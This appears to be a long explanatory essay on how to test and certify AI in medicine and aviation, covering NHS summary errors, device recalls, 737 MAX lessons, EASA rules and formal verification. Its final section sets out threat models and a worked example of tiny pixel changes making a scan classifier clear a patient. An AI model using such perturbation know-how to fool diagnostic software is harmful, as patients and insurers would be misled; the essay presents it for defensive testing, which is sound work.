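In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have (Nolan, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, 2025). He and a nurse found in his notes a summary generated by Annie, a tool from Anima Health. He had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and recorded chest pain, breathlessness and probable angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and drugs with doses. The letter supposedly came from "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

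That address looks like placeholder text from a template, so the tool may have written a sample letter instead of summarising the real one. Anima did not answer Fortune's questions, and the cause remains unknown.

An NHS representative called it a one-off case of human error, saying that a member of staff had noticed and corrected the mistakes, but then got distracted and saved the original version. That may well be true, but it explains only how the false summary got into the record. The software had still generated a false medical history for a patient, and the only safeguard was one person checking its output. Another NHS worker told Fortune that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

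The same weakness affects AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, has collected errors from some of the 27 scribes used in the English health service. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Omissions like that are harder to spot than inventions because nothing in the text looks odd to the reader.

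Regulators may not have tested these tools. Annie was registered in the lowest-risk class of medical device, alongside examination lights and bandages. According to the newsletter rationals, under British guidance from July 2026, medical device rules do not cover scribes that only transcribe, summarise or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A hospital or general practice may therefore be the first to test such a tool properly.

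Testing a diagnostic AI once on each letter is not enough to find its malfunctions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text questions.

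The questions weren't medical, and the researchers had built them from ones that at least one model had got wrong, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same error rates. The gap between the two scores still matters, because a practice that tests its software only once on each letter will overestimate how dependable it is. Even if a tool is right 97% of the time, a practice handling 200 letters a day would have six faulty summaries to catch.

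A better test uses old letters that staff have already summarised correctly. The tool should process each one several times, and the set should include difficult material such as a blank page, a crooked scan or a letter about two patients. Staff then compare every diagnosis, drug and dose with the source, and count invented and omitted details separately.

### Faulty data feeds

A sound model produces wrong scores if it receives wrong data. Suppose a sepsis model is built to take lactate, a blood chemical that rises in severe illness, in milligrams per decilitre. The laboratory switches to millimoles per litre, which makes the number for the same amount about nine times smaller. A dangerous result of 36 now arrives as 4, which the model treats as very low. The laboratory report is correct and the software is running normally, but the patient's risk score falls.

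Missing data can cause the same harm. Many models fill a gap with a typical value, so a patient whose results have not arrived can look healthier than she is. Epic acknowledges one such gap in its advice about scores calculated without an early blood count. A gap is more dangerous when nobody has flagged it, such as when a ward's monitors stop sending readings after a network change.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether the model or the data was at fault. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes at least 16 reports to the FDA alleging that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and declined to explain fully what had gone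 wrong.

Hospitals can test for these faults by causing them on purpose in a copy of the system. Engineers remove one input at a time, change its units or delay it by several hours, and note whether the software warns anyone. They should also compare the values that reached the model with the original records for a few dozen real patients. Neither check requires access to the inside of the model, so a hospital can do both without the supplier's help.

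### Updates that change the product

When a model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it without the hospital doing anything. The hospital's earlier test results then describe software it no longer uses. Documented clinical cases of harm from an unannounced update are hard to find, but that is little reassurance because the hospital may have no way of knowing that an update took place.

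Repeating a small test every day would reveal many such changes. *GardenBench* (2026), a general test for language models, costs less than $50 to run in full, so its developers can ask the same model the same questions at the same time each day. A hospital could do this with stored scans or letters. A language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model, so the hospital would first need a few weeks of results to learn how much variation is normal.

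The gravest allegations about an AI update concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The system had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that since the change, the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

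Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One report describes a punctured skull base, and another describes a leak of the fluid around the brain. In two more, patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that the AI caused any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the suits' claims, and both cases were pending when it published its report in February 2026.

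The rise from eight reports to at least 100 is weak evidence on its own, because the counts don't show how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in either period, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. It is also unclear which part of the system would have been at fault. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. An error in an instrument's position could also come from the tracking equipment, or from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head.

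The reports give good reason to investigate. Engineers could replay recorded operations through the old and new versions and measure how far each version's displayed position was from the true position. This comparison would be useful before any update to a device that people already trust, because they have less reason to check it.

### What recalls reveal

A recall is a formal action to correct a product or take it off the market, so recall records give a rough count of noticed faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44.

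The figure of 182 overstates the number of separate faults because the researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one flaw in several products would count several times. The timing of the recalls is more informative, as about 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Nearly all AI devices take that route, which does not require makers to test a device on patients first.

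Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, but later work makes it less certain that testing prevents recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% among those with one. But once the researchers accounted for other features, the link between missing information about such studies and recalls could have been due to chance.

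The clearest difference was that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software products. Many recalls may therefore have little to do with the learned component. The figures count a scanner that contains AI as an AI device even if it was recalled for overheating.

Recalls also miss many malfunctions. Lee and colleagues did not count software updates that companies hadn't labelled as recalls, and a supplier can fix a bad model with an ordinary update. A failure that nobody notices leads to no recall. A low recall rate for standalone software could mean that it is safe, or that its faults are easy to overlook or to patch without a recall.

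Reports to the FDA have similar limits. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Someone who reports a missed diagnosis may not know that software was involved.

### The order of tests before deployment

A hospital can learn little from national records about how a particular product will perform on its own patients, so it needs to test the product itself. It makes sense to begin with tests that cannot harm anyone and put patients at risk only after the software has passed them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, by Monnaka, Andrade-Silva and colleagues, describes a similar progression at a hospital in São Paulo, where a technical team checks a product's design, data protection and security before pilot testing begins.

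A hospital first runs the software on past cases with known outcomes, using images from its own scanners and the threshold it plans to use. If sensitivity is around 90%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 140 confirmed cases. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the hospital would have to screen 28,000 new people to find that many cases, but it may already have enough in its archive. The test set should include cancers that radiologists missed and that surfaced later, because otherwise the hospital is testing only whether the software can find what its staff already find.

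The hospital then looks at subgroups, which usually requires more cases. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, 140 cases will include about 14 from that group, too few to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 75%. The hospital can search further back in its archive or pool cases with nearby hospitals. If it still has too few, it should record that performance in the group is unknown, and it may keep a second reader for those patients.

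The next step is silent running, in which the software processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. This can reveal problems that tests on archived cases can't, such as late or incomplete data. At the same prevalence, a department screening 500 people a day would see about 50 cancers in 20 working days. That is too few to measure sensitivity precisely, but the roughly 540 alarms would be enough for a good estimate of the extra work.

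Silent running also shows how clinicians perform without the software, which is difficult to measure once they can see its output. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order antibiotics and blood cultures, and researchers commonly use those same orders to decide who had sepsis. An alert can therefore appear correct partly because it prompted the orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study of the second Epic model. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care.

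The last stage is limited use, in which one department or clinic acts on the output while the hospital keeps its previous staffing and second readers. This stage tests the people and the software together, because clinicians may accept wrong answers that they would have caught on their own. Managers should decide beforehand what result would make them stop, such as a set number of missed cases or a false alarm rate that staff cannot handle. Because so many recalls come in the first year after clearance, a hospital has good reason to continue this stage longer for a new product than for an established one. If the supplier changes the model during this stage, the hospital needs to test the new version from the beginning, starting with its archive.

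## Showing that learned software is safe enough to fly

A hospital can try new software in one clinic before relying on it elsewhere, but an aircraft maker has to show that a design is safe before it carries passengers. Regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

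### What went wrong on the 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on older 737s, which made the nose pitch up too easily in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was conventional software with no learned component.

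The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. On the Lion Air flight that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it did not need to. The pilots could bring the nose back up with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had also raised the most MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 degrees in its first design to 2.5 degrees, about half the stabiliser's full nose-down travel.

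Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push within seconds and respond as they would to any other runaway stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The real crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after the first crash had made MCAS public, cut the electric power to the stabiliser, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand.

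Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no commercial crash on record has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178, the main standard for airborne software. That can be true only if "failure" means departing from the software's requirements. MCAS did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong, so even a flawless check of the code against them would not have prevented either 737 MAX crash.

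Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event, and limits its nose-down push so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes don't depend on how engineers produced the software, so they would matter just as much for a learned component. A regulator who examined only that component's training data could miss all of them.

### One failure in a billion hours

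Aviation engineers list the ways each function can fail and grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade sets how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the software. The required rigor is expressed as a development assurance level (DAL), from A down to E. The last column of the table below gives the test hours needed to show each failure rate directly. These rates are for airliners, and small aircraft have looser ones.

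| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | DAL A | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew close to overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million | DAL B | 30 million |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | DAL C | 300,000 |
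| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | DAL D | 3,000 |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. When regulators set the target, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each one to occur once per billion hours. So the target applies to each kind of failure separately, not to the whole aircraft.

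Safety requirements depend on how engineers grade the severity of a failure, which in turn depends on how they assume people will respond. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS push in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to deal with it. If it had graded the push as catastrophic, a single sensor would have been unacceptable, since designers may not let any one failure cause a catastrophe.

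### Why test flights cannot prove it

A system that fails at a constant rate of r per hour has a probability of e^(−rT) of running for T hours without failing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, engineers need a failure-free test long enough that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing. That gives T = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is about three billion hours.

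A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to complete the test. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking, any change to the software would mean starting again. Simulators run faster than real time, but they measure the failure rate in a simulated world, which leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of.

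Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at NASA, made this argument about conventional software in 1993. They also rejected the obvious workaround of having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. Joint failures would be extremely rare if the versions failed independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Showing that the versions are independent takes about as much testing as showing the original failure rate.

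So nobody has ever shown by testing that flight control software meets the billion-hour target. Regulators instead accept evidence about how engineers built the software. DO-178C, the current version of the standard, sets 71 objectives for DAL A software and 26 for DAL D. Learned components would need no more test hours than other software, but they lack most of the evidence that regulators normally accept in place of those hours.

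Judging by the table, learned software might reasonably start in functions whose failure would be classed as no worse than major. A hundred aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would reach 300,000 hours in about ten months, so a developer could come close to demonstrating directly that the software meets the limit for major failures. At the next grade up, the same fleet would need 82 years.

### Why traceable requirements fit badly

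DO-178C relies on the usual practice of breaking requirements down until every piece of code has its specification. Engineers can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there. If they can't trace a line to a requirement, it adds behaviour that nobody asked for.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because the program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single picture can run nearly all of its code. A developer could report full coverage after a test that shows almost nothing about which aircraft the network will miss.

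Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of Daedalean, which makes the camera-based traffic detector for small aircraft, points out in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* that the company's neural networks are fixed before flight and give the same output for the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes this kind of determinism and that part of the problem is that neural networks break the assumption, which isn't quite right. The paper makes a stronger point when it quotes an earlier report for EASA, the European regulator, which describes the link between a learned system's requirements and its implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". This means an engineer can reproduce a network's mistake exactly but still have no requirement to trace it to.

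### Declaring where the software may operate

If engineers cannot trace each output to a rule, they can at least specify the conditions in which they have evidence that the outputs are good. Aviation calls these conditions the operational design domain. For a camera used to detect other aircraft, they might include daylight, visibility of more than five kilometres and a certain range of heights. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest guidance, describes the domain as a "proxy" for traceability.

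The developer then has to show that the data cover the domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each condition into ranges, which splits the domain into boxes, and check that every box holds enough examples. This can reveal gaps, such as a lack of pictures of gliders against snow under a low sun.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the difficulty is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of conditions. With ten bands per condition, five conditions make 100,000 boxes and ten make ten billion. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of aircraft in a given box takes about 300 examples without a miss, or 30 million examples across the five-condition domain. Developers can leave out combinations that never occur or merge boxes, but if they merge boxes, they need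 to explain why the detector should behave alike across them.

The boxes also contain only conditions that someone thought to list. A camera tested for weather and terrain might still do badly on an unusual paint scheme. Another problem is noticing in flight that the aircraft has left the domain. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system operating beyond its limits may stop giving answers, or give invented ones without alerting the user. AOPA reports that Daedalean's detector gets worse as visibility falls, so its crew would need some way to tell when visibility is too poor for it.

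### Proving properties of a small network

Formal verification replaces test cases with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a range. Most work on verifying aviation neural networks has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is meant to replace the conventional equipment airliners carry now.

To build ACAS X, engineers model how two aircraft might move, then compute a score for every possible advisory, such as "turn hard left" or "clear of conflict", in every situation. The scores are stored in a table, and the system gives the advisory with the best score. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily thinned horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes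 of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in far less space.

A compressed copy can contain errors that could turn an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method for searching such a network for errors. Engineers state a property, for example that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex then looks for an input that meets those conditions but breaks the property. If a complete search finds none, the property holds for every input that meets the conditions, including those no tester would have tried.

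Each of a network's 300 or so neurons adds up its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive ("on"), or zero if it is not ("off"). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is just linear arithmetic, so standard methods can do the search. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by leaving each neuron undecided for as long as possible and splitting the problem into on and off cases only when it has to.

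Katz and colleagues checked whether early ACAS Xu networks satisfied ten properties. They proved most of them, ran out of time on some searches, and in other cases found an exact encounter in which a network violated the property. Engineers can replay such a counterexample and retrain the network.

In the worst case, the method's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several newer tools for collision avoidance, which found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

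The other limit is that somebody has to write the property down, and faster computers would not change that. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" is easy to express as a range of distances and angles. Nobody knows how to write "this picture contains a glider" as a formula about pixels, which is largely why engineers use a network for the task. For camera systems, they can usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer.

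### Estimating failure rates from samples

Statistical methods estimate how often the network fails, but they don't provide a proof. They work on networks of any size and don't need access to the weights. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. Developers would then use a tool called RoMA to show that their network stays within that limit.

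RoMA takes one input, such as a picture the network classifies correctly, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set limit. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures in a category and averages the results.

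On ACAS Xu networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true figure and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is a good result for a general measure of robustness, but far short of aviation's targets. When failures are too rare to appear in the sample, the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that they don't always do so. An error too small to notice near the middle of the curve can be very large at the one-in-a-billion end.

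gRoMA limits the uncertainty in its average with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. To be 95% confident that the true average is no more than e worse than the measured one, it needs ln(20)/(2e²) samples. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 15,000 pictures. For a margin of one in 100,000, it is 15 billion.

gRoMA's number is also based only on pictures that the network originally got right, so a glider it always misses isn't counted. The altered copies contain random changes to known pictures, not new weather or unfamiliar aircraft, and Levy and Perl exclude deliberate interference. Such a certificate could be useful for comparing two versions of a detector, but it doesn't give the chance of a failure per flight hour.

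### Run-time monitors

Engineers who cannot show that a network is always right can try to limit the damage from its errors. A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked system that watches the learned component and overrides it when a limit is crossed. For example, if a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, a conventional monitor could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map and apply the brakes if the aircraft strays more than three metres from the centre line. Engineers could develop the monitor to the usual standard and treat the network as untrusted.

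If the network steers dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in a million, multiplying the two rates gives one failure of the pair in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here, because the multiplication assumes that the two fail independently. If one in a hundred of the network's errors happens in conditions that also disable the monitor, the pair fails once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times too often.

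A monitor also needs a separate source of information to check the network against. The taxiing aircraft has a map, but a camera system that detects gliders without transponders has nothing comparable. Its monitor can detect a dirty lens or thick fog, but not a glider that the network missed in a clear picture.

A monitor that took control because of a single faulty sensor would repeat the design error of MCAS, even if the learned component was working correctly. Designers therefore need to give the monitor a safe action to take. Stopping is safe on most taxiways, but there may be no equivalent in the air. Handing control back to a surprised crew is safe only to the extent that they are ready to take over.

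### Safety nets

Collision avoidance allows a stronger form of protection, because engineers have the original table and can compare the network with it entry by entry. A safety net stores the entries that the network gets wrong. Suppose the table has a million entries and the network reproduces 970,000 of them. Engineers put the other 30,000 in a small lookup table, which the system checks first. If the current situation is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

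Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested many network designs on two simplified public versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons worked best and reproduced at least 97% of the table entries. With the exceptions added, the package matched the original tables at every entry and was nearly 1,000 times smaller for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

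This is the most convincing of the remedies, but only within narrow limits. The exhaustive check covers the network's output only at the table's entries, and a real encounter almost always falls between two of them, so the guarantee holds only if the system rounds its inputs to the nearest entry. Earlier researchers checked continuous regions instead, dividing a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes, but they fixed both aircraft's speeds and covered only one moment in the encounter. The new study also fixes the speeds in the version for turns. The tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones it compressed.

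The "100% correct" in the paper's abstract means that the system agrees with the table. If the model used to build the table misjudges how pilots respond to an advisory, the safety net will reproduce the mistake, just as the MCAS code implemented flawed requirements. Most of the learned components that companies want to put in cockpits have no such table.

A review that Christensen and colleagues cite concludes that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Combining methods is sensible, but it helps less than it appears to if they all rely on the same list of operating conditions.

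### What Europe's regulator proposes

The latest version of EASA's scale of AI authority divides the upper three of its four levels, as mefby explains:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Makes every decision |
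| 2A | Acts automatically towards the person's goal | Can override it at any time |
| 2B | Shares a goal and works as a teammate | Can override it at any time |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions | Takes no part |

EASA grades the severity of a failure separately from the system's authority, because a Level 1 system that only gives advice could still contribute to a crash if the advice is bad and the crew has no time to check it. A Level 2 classification also does not show that people can intervene in practice. Pilots could override MCAS in principle, for example. EASA likewise warns that placing a human "in the loop" of an AI system is not enough without a workable role, suitable alerts and training.

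EASA has developed a process called learning assurance to replace the missing traceability. Conventional development follows a V shape, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through matching tests. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. Developers define the operating domain, collect and label data, keep the test data separate from the training data, train the model and check it against its requirements. They then freeze the model, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there, because a smaller computer may round numbers differently and change some answers.

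The draft rules EASA published in November 2025 turn these ideas into general specifications for Levels 1 and 2. The agency told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical AI systems may be and would not let them keep learning in service. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and install it as a controlled update. The draft excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* on the drone-regulation site 120magl. That exclusion seems right, because the available evidence falls far short of the billion-hour target.

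The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that AI should have no operational authority in safety-critical work, not even limited authority, and that regulators should certify it to the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, that would keep learned components out of the cockpit, because they cannot meet DO-178C's traceability requirements. EASA instead asks for different evidence and restricts how the components are used. The two sides disagree about whether that amounts to the same standard.

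Comments on the draft closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA still had to respond to them. A further proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for particular areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control, as the EU's AI Act requires.

In its June 2026 concept paper, EASA explores Level 3 and extends its guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The paper is not binding, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August. According to mefby, EASA accepts in the paper that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead for "bounded and managed uncertainty".

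The same essay describes the paper's idea of net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system does when it fails, but not the accidents it prevents. EASA suggests that a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable, because refusing an imperfect glider detector leaves pilots with no detector. The risk is that pilots come to rely on the detector and look out of the window less, which shrinks the benefit while the lower assurance level stays in place.

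Progress towards the higher levels will probably be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects the first at Level 3B in 2050.

### The American approach and the joint standard

The US regulator, the FAA, has no comparable set of draft rules. In August 2024 it published a roadmap for AI safety, whose principles include using existing regulation as far as possible and distinguishing "learned" AI from "learning" AI (FAA, 2024). Learned AI stays fixed after training, as in Daedalean's detector, while learning AI keeps changing in use. But the FAA also acknowledges, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that traditional design assurance cannot be relied on for such systems. The two positions are compatible if the FAA keeps its safety targets for the aircraft and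 accepts new kinds of evidence that a component meets them.

In practice, certification proceeds case by case. An industry participant in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* said the FAA wants companies to "help teach the regulator through incremental certification". Another argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever kind of software is inside. That is reasonable when a failure would be minor, but when it would be catastrophic, the three-billion-hour calculation rules out relying on behaviour alone, so how engineers built the feature also matters.

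Working case by case lets a regulator learn from a real product before it writes rules, which is an advantage when the methods are this immature. But it leaves a company planning a new system with less guidance. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies of any kind on 28 September 2026. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European policies as complementary but different, and recommends ways to align them or let them coexist.

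A new technical standard may close part of the gap. The standards bodies SAE International, in the US, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. It uses the W-shaped process and relies on existing standards for ordinary software and hardware where possible. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, predicts that EASA will accept the standard as a way to comply with its future rules.

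In a presentation based on a draft, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) limited the document's first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, in functions up to DAL C. They excluded information security. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

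### The wait for a first certificate

In October 2025, AOPA reported that no safety-critical learned component had been certified in civil aviation, and no regulator seems to have announced such a certificate since. Learned software may well be flying in functions where a failure has little effect on safety, because those functions need much less evidence.

AIN reported in 2025 that Daedalean, the company most likely to be first, was seeking approval at DAL C for both versions of its traffic detector, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, with the FAA and EASA working in parallel. When AOPA published its report, PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and the third was due to start that summer.

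The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave it as early 2025. AIN later reported the end of that year, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA manager who thought a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. In these reports, neither the company nor the regulators explain the delay. A problem with the product could be the cause, but two regulators are also working out how to certify such a product while they assess this one. In August 2025 the drone maker Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft, which may have changed Daedalean's priorities.

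PilotEye adds to a pilot's own lookout and to existing traffic equipment, so when it misses a glider, the pilot still has a chance to see it. Even if the application succeeded, the DAL C evidence would support only that use. If pilots began to leave the lookout to the camera, the same miss could end in a collision, and the certified software would be doing a more critical job than the one the regulators had assessed.

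## Testing diagnostic AI against deliberate attack

When a hospital tests its software on past scans, it learns how often the software makes mistakes by chance, but an attacker looks for an input that makes it fail. A detector that catches 90% of the cancers in an archive could therefore miss every cancer in scans that somebody has tampered with, and ordinary testing would not reveal this.

### Who would attack, and what they need to reach

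Security engineers begin with a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system, what they would gain and which parts of it they can access. Fraud is the most obvious motive in medicine. US insurers use software to help decide which claims to pay, and *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how doctors already adjust their claims to get past it. The Endocrine Society, for example, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to leave out the billing code for metabolic syndrome, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested entering the codes for the component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor chose them to influence the insurer's decision.

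Fraudsters supply the data themselves, so they don't need to break into a computer system. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier rated the photograph malignant, a dishonest dermatologist could alter the photograph before sending it. Other attackers would need access to a hospital's network. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) suggest that an extortionist could change a few scans and demand money for revealing which ones, or that a state could add a tumour to a political candidate's scan.

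| Attacker | Possible gain | What they need to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest clinic | Payment for unnecessary treatment | Images and records it submits itself |
| Sponsor of a drug trial | Better trial results | Its own trial's images |
| Extortionist | A ransom for revealing which scans are false | The hospital's image archive or network |
| Insider | Revenge or a bribe | A login they already have |
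| State | The withdrawal of a hostile politician | The network and the target's appointment |
| Spreader of medical misinformation | Influence over a model's advice | Web pages that developers collect as training data |

*FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, 2019) suggests asking whether the people who send in the data want something different from the people who run the software. In breast screening, both usually want a correct answer, so the main threats are outsiders and disgruntled staff. If an insurer used the same detector to approve biopsies, clinics would have a reason to fool it. A hospital therefore needs a separate threat model for each function in its dependence inventory, because a single threat model for the whole product would miss this difference.

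Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack they have the model's weights, and in a black-box attack they don't.

### Why tiny changes can flip a classifier

A very simple classifier can show the principle. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and flags the scan if the total is above zero. In this example, the scan has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier flags a scan with a total of 0.6.

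Suppose an attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Hardly anyone would notice a 1% change in brightness. But each changed pixel lowers the total by 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.4, and the software clears the patient.

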